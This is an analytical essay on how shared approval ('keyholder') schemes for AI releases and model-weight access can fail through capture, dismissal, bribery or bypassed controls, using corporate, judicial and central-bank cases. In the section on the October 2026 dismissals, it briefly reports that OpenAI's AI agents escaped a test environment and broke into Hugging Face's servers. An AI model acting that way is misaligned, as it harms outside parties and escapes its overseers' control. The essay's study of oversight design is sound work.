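A computer that enforces dual control checks for two credentials but cannot detect whether two people are using them. Randazzo and colleagues found companies where several users shared a password, and one where everybody's default password was their office number, which colleagues knew. In such companies, one person may be able to give both required approvals. Hardware keys make this harder, but people in a hurry still lend them to colleagues.

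Failing to revoke old access causes similar trouble. One credit union in the 2004 study dismissed a system administrator and disabled his account, but forgot his remote connection and did not change the master password. He put the system out of action for three days. Cummings and colleagues often found that staff had gathered privileges over years of employment and that nobody had reviewed the total until after the crime. A keyholder who moves from the requesting team to the approving team and keeps both permissions could make and approve the same request. The thief who emptied the Ronin bridge used a signing permission that one organisation had given another and forgotten to revoke.

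Punjab National Bank's unconnected terminals are an example of a different kind of failure, in which the control works but the insider bypasses it. Bunn once visited a Russian institute where staff had to walk through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, to leave a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Every insider therefore knew that a theft was less likely to be detected on a Thursday. An AI company would have a similar weakness if a backup, test cluster or emergency procedure let someone copy model weights without the second approval that the main store requires.

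Cummings and colleagues also found managers who openly used their authority to get around a rule. More than one altered customers' account statements and then, against the rules, insisted on delivering them by hand as a courtesy. Subordinates are slow to report a superior for breaking such rules. If the person who requests access to a sensitive system manages the person who approves it, the approval may mean only that the subordinate wanted to avoid conflict.

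Warnings are the hardest of these failures to judge. At Barings and Société Générale, checkers noticed that something was wrong, then accepted an explanation that came from the suspect or rested on his word. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or co-worker before the attack. But that figure covers only the guilty, so it doesn't show how often innocent employees raise the same concerns. Nobody has published how many alerts an honest trader at Société Générale generated in the same period, and if the typical number was 40, Kerviel's 70 or so would have stood out less than they do now. The better lesson is that the checkers needed confirmation from someone other than the suspect. A call to the supposed other party to one of Kerviel's fictitious trades would have exposed it, whatever the number of alerts.

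### The recorder at OpenAI

AI companies have to trust their staff in similar ways. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. Alfozan had worked at the company since July 2025. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded it had been there for about two days. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, but security cameras had recorded him nearby on several dates.

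The room itself had no camera until OpenAI added one, which filmed Alfozan going in and checking behind the television, according to the FBI's account in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain what he might have wanted the recordings for.

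On 19 October a federal judge ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets on which his wife and infant son left the country that month (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). His lawyer gave a more sympathetic account, quoted in the headline of Combs (2026), *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*. The prosecutors' claims come from a complaint and from bail arguments about whether he would flee, and a trial would require much stronger proof.

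Here too there had been earlier warnings, though only general ones. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to the company's leaders and board, arguing that foreign governments, among others, could obtain sensitive information about its technology. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach. None of this shows that anyone had reason to suspect Alfozan, and former employees' statements after the event that they were not surprised are weaker evidence than a dated memo would be.

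If the allegations are true, the hiring process let in someone who would spy on the company, and an ordinary staff pass got him close to a room he had no right to enter. Researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI's multi-party approval for access to weights works, because nobody has described Alfozan as a keyholder and a person can plant a recorder without anyone's approval. It is only indirectly relevant to keyholders. Executives who approve releases meet in such rooms, and an eavesdropper could learn which approver has doubts, who owes whom a favour and who might give way under pressure.

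## Can one faction choose enough of the keyholders?

A faction that chooses the keyholders can fill the posts with people who already agree with it, so it doesn't need to bug their meetings or find out which of them will give way. The way to check for this is to count how many independent authorities appointed the members of a quorum, rather than how many members it has.

Suppose nine keyholders share control of an act and any five can authorise it. If one authority appoints five of them, it can assemble a quorum from its own appointees, so the count of authorities needed is one. If three authorities appoint three keyholders each, the count is two, because any two of them together appoint six. In general, for a quorum of k keyholders, the count is the number of authorities it takes to reach at least k when their appointees are added up, starting with the authority that appoints the most.

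Two authorities count as one if the same people run both or if one selects the other, so each appointment has to be traced back to whoever made the first choice. If the count is one, the choice of keyholders depends entirely on that authority. This doesn't prove capture, since the authority may choose well.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects four of the company's seven directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. A single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of that vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

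Four directors are a majority, so the trust can choose a majority by itself and the count is one. Anthropic intended this because it wanted most directors to answer to people with no financial interest in the company. But Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If whoever gives that approval can refuse freely, the trust can choose only three directors by itself, and the count rises to two.

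Vacancies can also undo a majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out who held each seat before the share sale. Ordinary shareholders had elected the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president. Holders of preferred stock, the class that investors in private companies usually buy, had elected a third director. The trust had four seats, but one of its directors resigned in May 2026 and had not been replaced by 7 October. That left three directors on each side, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so for more than four months the directors the trust had not chosen could have prevailed.

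The trust had been slow to fill vacancies before. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier LessWrong post, criticized the trust for not replacing two trustees who had left or filling an empty board seat.

Anthropic said in 2023 that its board had picked the first five trustees after a year-long search and that trustees would elect their own successors. They serve one-year terms and can be re-elected without limit. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four sitting trustees, of whom only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, belonged to the original group. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026 and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was empty.

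The company still has some influence over the choice of trustees. Anthropic says the trustees select new members "in consultation with the company", and Zinner reports that they must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq usually requires such committees to be independent, but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Notice alone does not let the committee refuse a candidate, but it lets Amodei object before the appointment, and the trustees may prefer to avoid a quarrel.

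The same tracing applies to the four approvals that Anthropic's policy can require for a deployment. The trust gives one approval itself and elects most of the board, which selects the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee. Formally, all four approvals trace back to the trust. In practice, much of the influence may run from executives to the trust, because trustees depend on executives for most of what they know about a model.

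### Who can undo the trust?

Anyone who can abolish an appointing authority has power over everyone it appoints. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's lawyers, describes three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders can agree to a change. The trustees and the directors could also amend it, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises over time. The lawyers call this a failsafe that protects stockholders if the trustees misuse their powers.

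Whether founders or investors could use the failsafe depends on how Anthropic counts the votes. If the founders' special share counts as it does in a general vote, the failsafe mainly adds to their power, because nobody can reach a supermajority without them. The founders would need about a third of the other votes to reach a two-thirds threshold and about 70% to reach 85%. If votes follow ownership instead, the founders have roughly a tenth and Amazon and Google together have 28%, which gives the big investors a path to removing the trust.

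Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also creates a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on "certain limited matters". Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that these votes would break ties on some corporate issues. Employees are a promising third authority, since they see the work and there are thousands of them. But their shares do not elect directors, so they do not affect who chooses the board.

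Critics disagree about whether the trust has too little power or too much. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, also on LessWrong, argued that investors might be able to overrule it. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think that such guardians may have too much power. They object that both Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions from investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up. They cite the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where they think a board charged with guarding the company's social mission harmed both investors and the mission. They consider Anthropic's failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", a sensible response to that risk.

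Both criticisms can be right, because a trust is a weak check on investors who can dissolve it, but is dangerous if nobody can dissolve it and its members choose badly. When Anthropic announced the trust, it called it an experiment and said it had included the failsafe because such a design is hard to get right the first time. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

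Outsiders have had to judge this without important documents. On 7 October 2026, loops noted that neither the trust's governing agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Anthropic's filing for its share sale included 33 exhibits, in which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Even so, Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

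### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of that company, so a single body chooses the whole board.

The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI made this commitment to a state official, whereas Anthropic's nearest equivalent, approval by its board and trust, rests on a voluntary policy that Anthropic can revise.

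Only the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates has to approve a release. The committee can halt one, but that power is weaker than a required approval. A keyholder whose approval is required can stop a release by doing nothing, while the committee has to learn of a problem, agree about it and act before the launch.

The foundation is also less separate from the company than its legal form implies, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. When the foundation reviews a company decision, those directors are reviewing their own decisions. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's 26% stake in the company adds to the temptation. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, own no Anthropic shares and are paid only for their time. Still, Aprill thought the settlement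 protected the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants.

OpenAI has taken some steps towards separating its foundation's board from its company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Neither can vote on the company's commercial plans, so neither has to defend them later. But if the committee decides by majority, an independent chair can't halt a release unless enough other members agree, so their independence matters as much as the chair's.

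Christiano was also one of Anthropic's first five trustees. Few people understand advanced AI well enough for these posts, so separate authorities tend to choose from the same small group. Their appointees may share assumptions, friends and former employers, and so could fail for the same reason even though different authorities chose them.

### Poland's Constitutional Tribunal

Poland shows how quickly a determined majority can take over a body with a single appointing authority. The Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, has 15 judges. The lower house of parliament, the Sejm, elects each by simple majority for a single nine-year term, and the president swears them in.

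In October 2015, shortly before losing an election, Poland's governing coalition elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal. Three were for seats that fell vacant before the new parliament met, and two were for seats that would fall vacant afterwards. The Law and Justice party, which won the election, accused its predecessors of packing the court. President Andrzej Duda, who came from the same party, refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm declared their elections void and chose five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them in the early hours of 3 December. Later that day the tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had been entitled to fill the first three seats but not the other two.

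The tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, did not let the three new judges who had taken the disputed seats hear cases. Parliament then passed a law in December 2015 that required at least 13 judges to hear the most important cases and a two-thirds majority to decide them. Only 12 judges were hearing cases at the time, so the tribunal could not have heard the most important ones under the new rule. The 12 struck the law down anyway in March 2016, and the government refused to publish the judgment.

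Rzepliński's term ended that December. His successor, whom the new majority had elected, seated the three disputed judges. By mid-2017 Law and Justice had chosen more than half of the bench, and it would not have had that majority without those three. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel that included one of them was not a tribunal established by law, but by then the Polish court had been deciding cases with the disputed judges for years.

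Staggered terms should have slowed this down. With 15 seats and nine-year terms, a four-year parliament can expect to fill 15 × 4/9, or between six and seven seats, just short of a majority. This assumes that vacancies arrive evenly and that everyone accepts the existing judges. In 2015, five seats came open within weeks of each other, and not everyone accepted the existing judges.

Law and Justice's appointees did not always vote as the party wanted. Piotr Pszczółkowski, whom it had put on the tribunal in 2015, was one of two judges who dissented in 2020 when the tribunal removed the main legal ground for abortion in Poland. But a faction with most of the seats can still win a vote when one or two of its appointees dissent.

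### Independent on paper

People can come to serve a faction that did not choose them. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth millions to a few firms but cost each member of the public too little to be worth fighting, so the firms work much harder to influence regulators. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many lorries and where lorries were less of a threat to railways.

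Stigler's reasoning about incentives applies to shared control of AI. A delayed release may cost a developer billions, while the delay gives each member of the public only a small reduction in risk, so the developer has far more reason to care who holds the keys. Later events cast doubt on how inevitable his theory makes capture look. Within a decade of its publication, the United States had deregulated its airlines and much of its road haulage, against the wishes of most established carriers.

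Influence can also come through a keyholder's next job. In *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó found mixed evidence about the revolving door between regulators and industry. Research on the US Federal Communications Commission found that commissioners who later took industry jobs tended to side with the industry more in their final year in office. But a regulator who hopes for an industry job also has a reason to become expert, and banning such moves would keep some of the best-informed people out of regulation. This dilemma is sharper in AI because so much of the knowledge is inside the companies.

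Political scientists have compared regulators' formal independence with their actual independence. Martino Maggetti studied 16 Western European regulators in 2007 and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In 2013, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop used a different measure, how often agency heads lost their posts after a change of government. They found that formal independence helped, as did the rule of law and the number of political bodies able to block a change. Formal independence is therefore worth having, but by itself it is a poor guide to how a particular keyholder will behave.

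### Which remedies raise the count?

Of the usual remedies, only splitting appointments among several authorities directly raises the number of authorities a faction must control to choose a majority. Italy's constitutional court has 15 judges, like Poland's, but parliament, the president and the country's highest courts choose five each. A faction that controls parliament would need at least three judges chosen by the others to reach a majority of eight. Splitting works only if the authorities are separate. Anthropic's board had three sources of directors before the share sale, and now it has two, because the founders' 50.1% vote also decides the seat that preferred shareholders used to fill.

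Supermajority confirmation makes an authority seek support beyond its own faction. The Italian parliament needs a two-thirds majority to elect a constitutional judge, or three-fifths after the third ballot. This rules out the kind of party-line vote that filled the Polish tribunal, but it can also leave seats empty. At the start of 2025 the Italian court had only 11 judges, the minimum it needs to sit, because parliament had not agreed on the other four. In an AI company, the effect of a vacancy depends on the voting rule. A vacancy makes approval harder if a release needs four votes out of seven seats whether or not all are filled, but it may make approval easier if the chief executive can break a tie, as at Anthropic before the share sale.

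Staggered terms delay a takeover, especially when the terms are long. Reuters reports that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once most co-founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Someone who then won control of the general vote would need several elections to replace the directors elected by that vote. The trust's one-year renewable terms have the opposite effect, because a majority of trustees could decline to renew a dissenting colleague within months. A single long term, as in Poland and Italy, would remove that power.

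Having an outside body nominate keyholders helps as long as the faction cannot take over that body. In Poland, the National Council of the Judiciary nominated candidates for the ordinary courts, and judges used to elect the judges who sat on it. A 2017 law gave that choice to the Sejm, and the council went on nominating judges under its old name. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, and its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are directors whom loops traced to the trust. A legal requirement would stop a company from abolishing such a committee, but it would have to specify who appoints the members to affect how many keyholders a faction can choose.

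Requiring keyholders to have no financial stake in the company does not change how many of them one faction can choose. It weakens one reason for an independent appointee to side with the company, which matters most when a single body appoints a majority, as at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The requirement is fairly easy to verify because shareholdings leave records, while friendship, admiration for a founder and the wish to keep an influential position leave almost none. A trustee with no shares may also hope to work for the company later, so a rule against owning stock needs a waiting period before trustees can take a job there.

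## Can a keyholder refuse and keep the key?

A keyholder who owns no shares in the company and wants no job there can still lose the post for refusing. If the appointing authority can dismiss keyholders who refuse and choose their successors, it can keep replacing them until one agrees, so each refusal only delays the act (the replacement problem).

Suppose each potential keyholder has a one-in-three chance of complying. With a single keyholder, the authority has to remove two people on average before it finds one who complies. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it has to remove about four. The higher threshold therefore adds only about two dismissals, and fewer in practice, because the authority will look for candidates who seem likely to comply. The time each replacement takes matters more. Four replacements might take an afternoon if the authority can appoint by email, or two years if each successor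 needs a six-month confirmation.

### One evening in 1973

On Saturday 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Cox had refused to stop seeking recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson resigned rather than obey. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The third in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox that evening. Newspapers called these events the Saturday Night Massacre.

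Bork was not obviously a worse man than Richardson or Ruckelshaus. They had promised the Senate that they would protect the special prosecutor, and he had not. He thought the president was entitled to give the order, and Richardson urged him to stay so that the department would still have a leader. An authority that can go down a list of officials until one complies may therefore reach someone who does so for respectable reasons.

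A regulation also protected Cox by allowing his removal only for "extraordinary improprieties". A federal judge ruled in November that his dismissal had been illegal, but Cox did not return.

The refusals still achieved a good deal. They showed the public that two senior officials thought the order was wrong, and the uproar was so great that Nixon agreed three days later to hand over the recordings. Bork appointed a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, and promised that Nixon would not remove him without a consensus among eight congressional leaders. Jaworski pursued further recordings as far as the Supreme Court, which ruled against Nixon in July 1974, and Nixon resigned that August. All this depended on having time to repair the damage, which Jaworski could do by taking up Cox's investigation. If the third person in line had instead released a model's weights, nobody could have taken them back.

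### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, and no shareholder or official could dismiss them. On 17 November four of them removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, technology executive Adam D'Angelo, policy researcher Helen Toner and entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was removed as chair and resigned from the company the same day.

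Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday he came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

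The directors had acted within their powers, and nobody used a power to remove them. They gave way because, without staff, the company would have been useless to its mission and to everyone else. A board that can dismiss a chief executive still depends on employees who can resign and on an investor that supplies the money and computers.

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. Stokel-Walker reports its central finding that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, led to the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had also moved quickly, and had not warned the main people affected, held a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond.

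People who read the reversal as capture point out that employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and that the deal was in danger without Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that his worries about the company's culture predated the crisis, but he thought the removal of three directors focused on safety had settled the matter. People who read the reversal as a correction reply that almost everyone who worked with Altman wanted him back, and that the directors never gave the staff a good enough reason to change their minds.

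The review doesn't settle the dispute about motives, because the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the reversal and published only a summary. But the order of events may matter more. The staff forced the board out before anyone had examined its reasons, so the same pressure might have worked just as well against a board with good reasons that it could not make public.

### The dismissals of October 2026

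Keyholders rely on staff who hold no key but see problems early, and a company can remove those staff much more easily than it can remove a director. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that an internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organisation. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the three published a letter a week later, and that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement.

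According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and committed a "breach of trust". OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say what each of them had done.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Korbak was METR's technical contact for that investigation, and he says talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes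 OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time. They fear that their former colleagues no longer know what is allowed and are now afraid to speak. To decide between the two accounts, an outsider would need to see the policies, the material the three shared, and a record of how OpenAI had treated others who shared similar material.

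None of the three was a keyholder, because no release needed their approval. But they addressed their letter to bodies that included the Safety and Security Committee, which has to hear of a problem before it can halt a release. If staff have become afraid to raise problems, the committee is weaker than it was in September, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

### Governors who leave early

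Central banks provide the best statistics on officials whom governments would like to overrule, because most governments at some point want lower interest rates than their central bank does. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared 72 countries between 1950 and 1989, scoring how much independence each country's law gave the central bank and counting how often the bank's governor changed.

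In industrial countries, stronger legal independence for central banks went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference, but countries that changed governors more often had higher inflation. Argentina's governors lasted about 13 months on average, while Iceland's lasted more than 30 years. Cukierman and colleagues suspected that governors who usually leave before the next election have little real independence, whatever the law provides.

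Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence. High inflation can lead to a governor's removal, so inflation probably causes some turnover as well as resulting from it. A governor can also last for decades by doing what the government wants, as Cukierman and colleagues recognised. Rapid turnover among the keyholders of an AI system would therefore be a warning sign, especially if departures followed refusals, but long service would be only weak evidence of independence.

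In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder looked for political pressure whether or not it led to a removal. She searched analysts' country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and found that about a tenth of the banks came under pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Banks with strong legal independence also came under pressure, and pressure was associated with higher inflation. Her figures are more likely to be too low than too high because they leave out pressure the analysts never heard about, such as a private telephone call.

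### Two removals, two rulings

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled on two attempts by President Donald Trump to remove officials whom the law protected. One official was Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed her removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these when he dismissed her and another Democratic commissioner in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

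The court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled a precedent that had protected such commissioners since 1935, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The protection ended when a dispute over it reached a court with a different view of the constitution.

The other official was Lisa Cook, one of seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump announced her removal over allegations, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay while she fights the case.

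The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court majority rejected the government's argument that no court could review a president's finding of cause. The majority held that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to rebut them, perhaps only in writing, and that a court can keep a governor in office during the case. It did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify removal. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* adds that Chief Justice John Roberts told the lower courts to check whether the charges were a pretext.

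The White House then began to supply the missing procedure. In August it gave Cook three weeks to respond to the allegations, according to Semafor's *Trump takes his second swing at Fed's Cook* (2026). In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her and ordered her to attend a hearing, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The committee's three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the person he appointed to lead the federal agency on workplace discrimination.

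In November Cook declined to attend the White House hearing, and her lawyer called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee can recommend her dismissal without hearing from her, though the courts can still review a dismissal. The protection has so far kept her in office for more than a year after the president tried to remove her. Whether it prevents her removal or only delays it depends on what the courts accept as cause.

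Slaughter spent much of her case out of office, because the Supreme Court suspended a lower court's order that had let her keep working. For a keyholder, being out of office during the dispute could matter more than the final ruling. If an AI company could dismiss a keyholder, appoint a willing successor and release a model within three days, a judgment in the first keyholder's favour two years later would come too late to stop the release.

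### Protections that slow the replacements

Long, staggered terms slow a takeover only if the authority cannot dismiss keyholders before their terms end. The Federal Reserve's staggered terms should let a president fill only two of the seven seats in four years. But governors often leave early, and a president who can make the job unpleasant enough may fill seats faster without dismissing anyone.

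A rule that keyholders can be removed only for cause gives them little protection without three further rules. The scheme has to define cause, someone the remover did not choose has to judge whether there is cause, and no successor should be able to use the key before that judgment. Cook has the third protection for now, but the courts have not finished defining cause, and she has no other definition to rely on. The president chose every member of the committee that the White House formed to hear her case.

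The rule for vacancies determines whether an authority can get a request approved just by dismissing the keyholders who refuse it. Suppose three of five keyholders refuse and the authority dismisses all three. The remaining two can approve the request if approval needs a majority of those still in office, but if it always needs three votes, the authority must also appoint a replacement who will approve it.

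The US Federal Trade Commission counts its quorum from the members in office, so it kept working with two of its five seats filled after the dismissals of March 2025. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, by contrast needs three members by law. When Trump dismissed board member Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, only two members remained, and the board could not decide cases for most of the year. This harmed workers waiting for rulings, but for a body that controls the release of model weights, being unable to act would be the safe outcome.

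The fixed threshold protects only keyholders whose approval an act requires. OpenAI's safety committee has to step in to halt a release, so it could not stop one if its seats were empty. A body like this also needs a rule that releases wait until it has enough members to act.

A keyholder who refuses may have to fight the company's lawyers. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that, during the crisis of November 2023, a lawyer for OpenAI claimed that the directors would breach their legal duties if they did not resign and the company fell apart. She disagreed, because the non-profit's duty was to its mission and not to the survival of the business. A director without her own lawyer would have found it harder to say so. Keyholders therefore need independent counsel whom they choose and the company pays for, and an indemnity, meaning a promise to cover their legal costs and any damages. The indemnity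 has to continue after dismissal, and it should exclude bribery and other deliberate wrongdoing.

### The cost of protecting the wrong person

Each of these protections also helps a keyholder who is corrupt, negligent or bad at the job. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the majority argued that officials must answer to the president, who answers to the voters, and that they can't do so if he can't remove them. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that sharing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The argument has some force outside government too. If five protected keyholders wrongly block a safe and useful model, each can blame the other four, and nobody can replace any of them for years.

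The threshold determines how much harm a protected keyholder can do. A 3-of-5 rule tolerates two bad keyholders, so the process for removing them can be slow and fair. Under a 5-of-5 rule a single bad keyholder can block everything, so a removal process that takes more than a year would be intolerable.

Removal is too slow for an emergency, such as proof that a keyholder has sold an approval. The scheme can also allow suspension, which freezes the key at once without passing it to anyone else. If the threshold stays at three, the authority gains nothing by suspending people who refuse, because it still needs three approvals from those who remain. It could, however, block a body whose job is to halt things by suspending its members, so the power to suspend them should belong to someone other than the managers the body might halt.

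## What does it cost to bribe a quorum?

A faction that can neither appoint nor dismiss keyholders may still be able to bribe them. The simplest estimate of the cost is the price of bribing one keyholder times k, the number who must approve an act. By that estimate, a 3-of-5 rule makes an act three times as expensive to buy as it would be if one person controlled it, but the actual cost can be far lower.

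### Paying only for the decisive vote

Suppose five keyholders share control of an action, any three can authorise it, and each of the five would lose 10 if it went ahead. The 10 can stand for thousands of dollars or anything else they care about. A briber who simply buys three approvals has to pay each keyholder a little more than 10, say 11, for a total of 33.

Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that an outsider can get the same result for almost nothing. The briber promises each of the five keyholders 11 if their approval proves decisive, meaning that exactly three people approve and they are one of them. For any other approval the briber promises a token 0.1. Each keyholder then considers what the other four might do:

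- If none or one of the others approves, the act fails anyway, so approving earns 0.1 at no cost.
- If exactly two of the others approve, this keyholder decides the matter. Approving brings 11 and a loss of 10, which is better than the nothing that comes from refusing.
- If three or four of the others approve, the act goes ahead anyway. The keyholder loses 10 either way, and approving adds 0.1.

Approving is better in every case, so all five approve. No single approval is then decisive, so the briber owes only five token payments, 0.5 in all, for an act that costs the keyholders 50. A lone keyholder would have demanded 11. Promising one another to refuse doesn't help the five unless they can enforce the promise, because each still does better by breaking it.

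The trick requires at least one more approval than the threshold, which is impossible under a 5-of-5 rule. If all five keyholders approve, each approval is decisive, so the briber owes each of them 11.

| Rule | Cost of buying k approvals outright | Cost with decisive-vote offers |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 33 | 33 |
| 3-of-5 | 33 | almost nothing |
| 4-of-5 | 44 | almost nothing |
| 5-of-5 | 55 | 55 |

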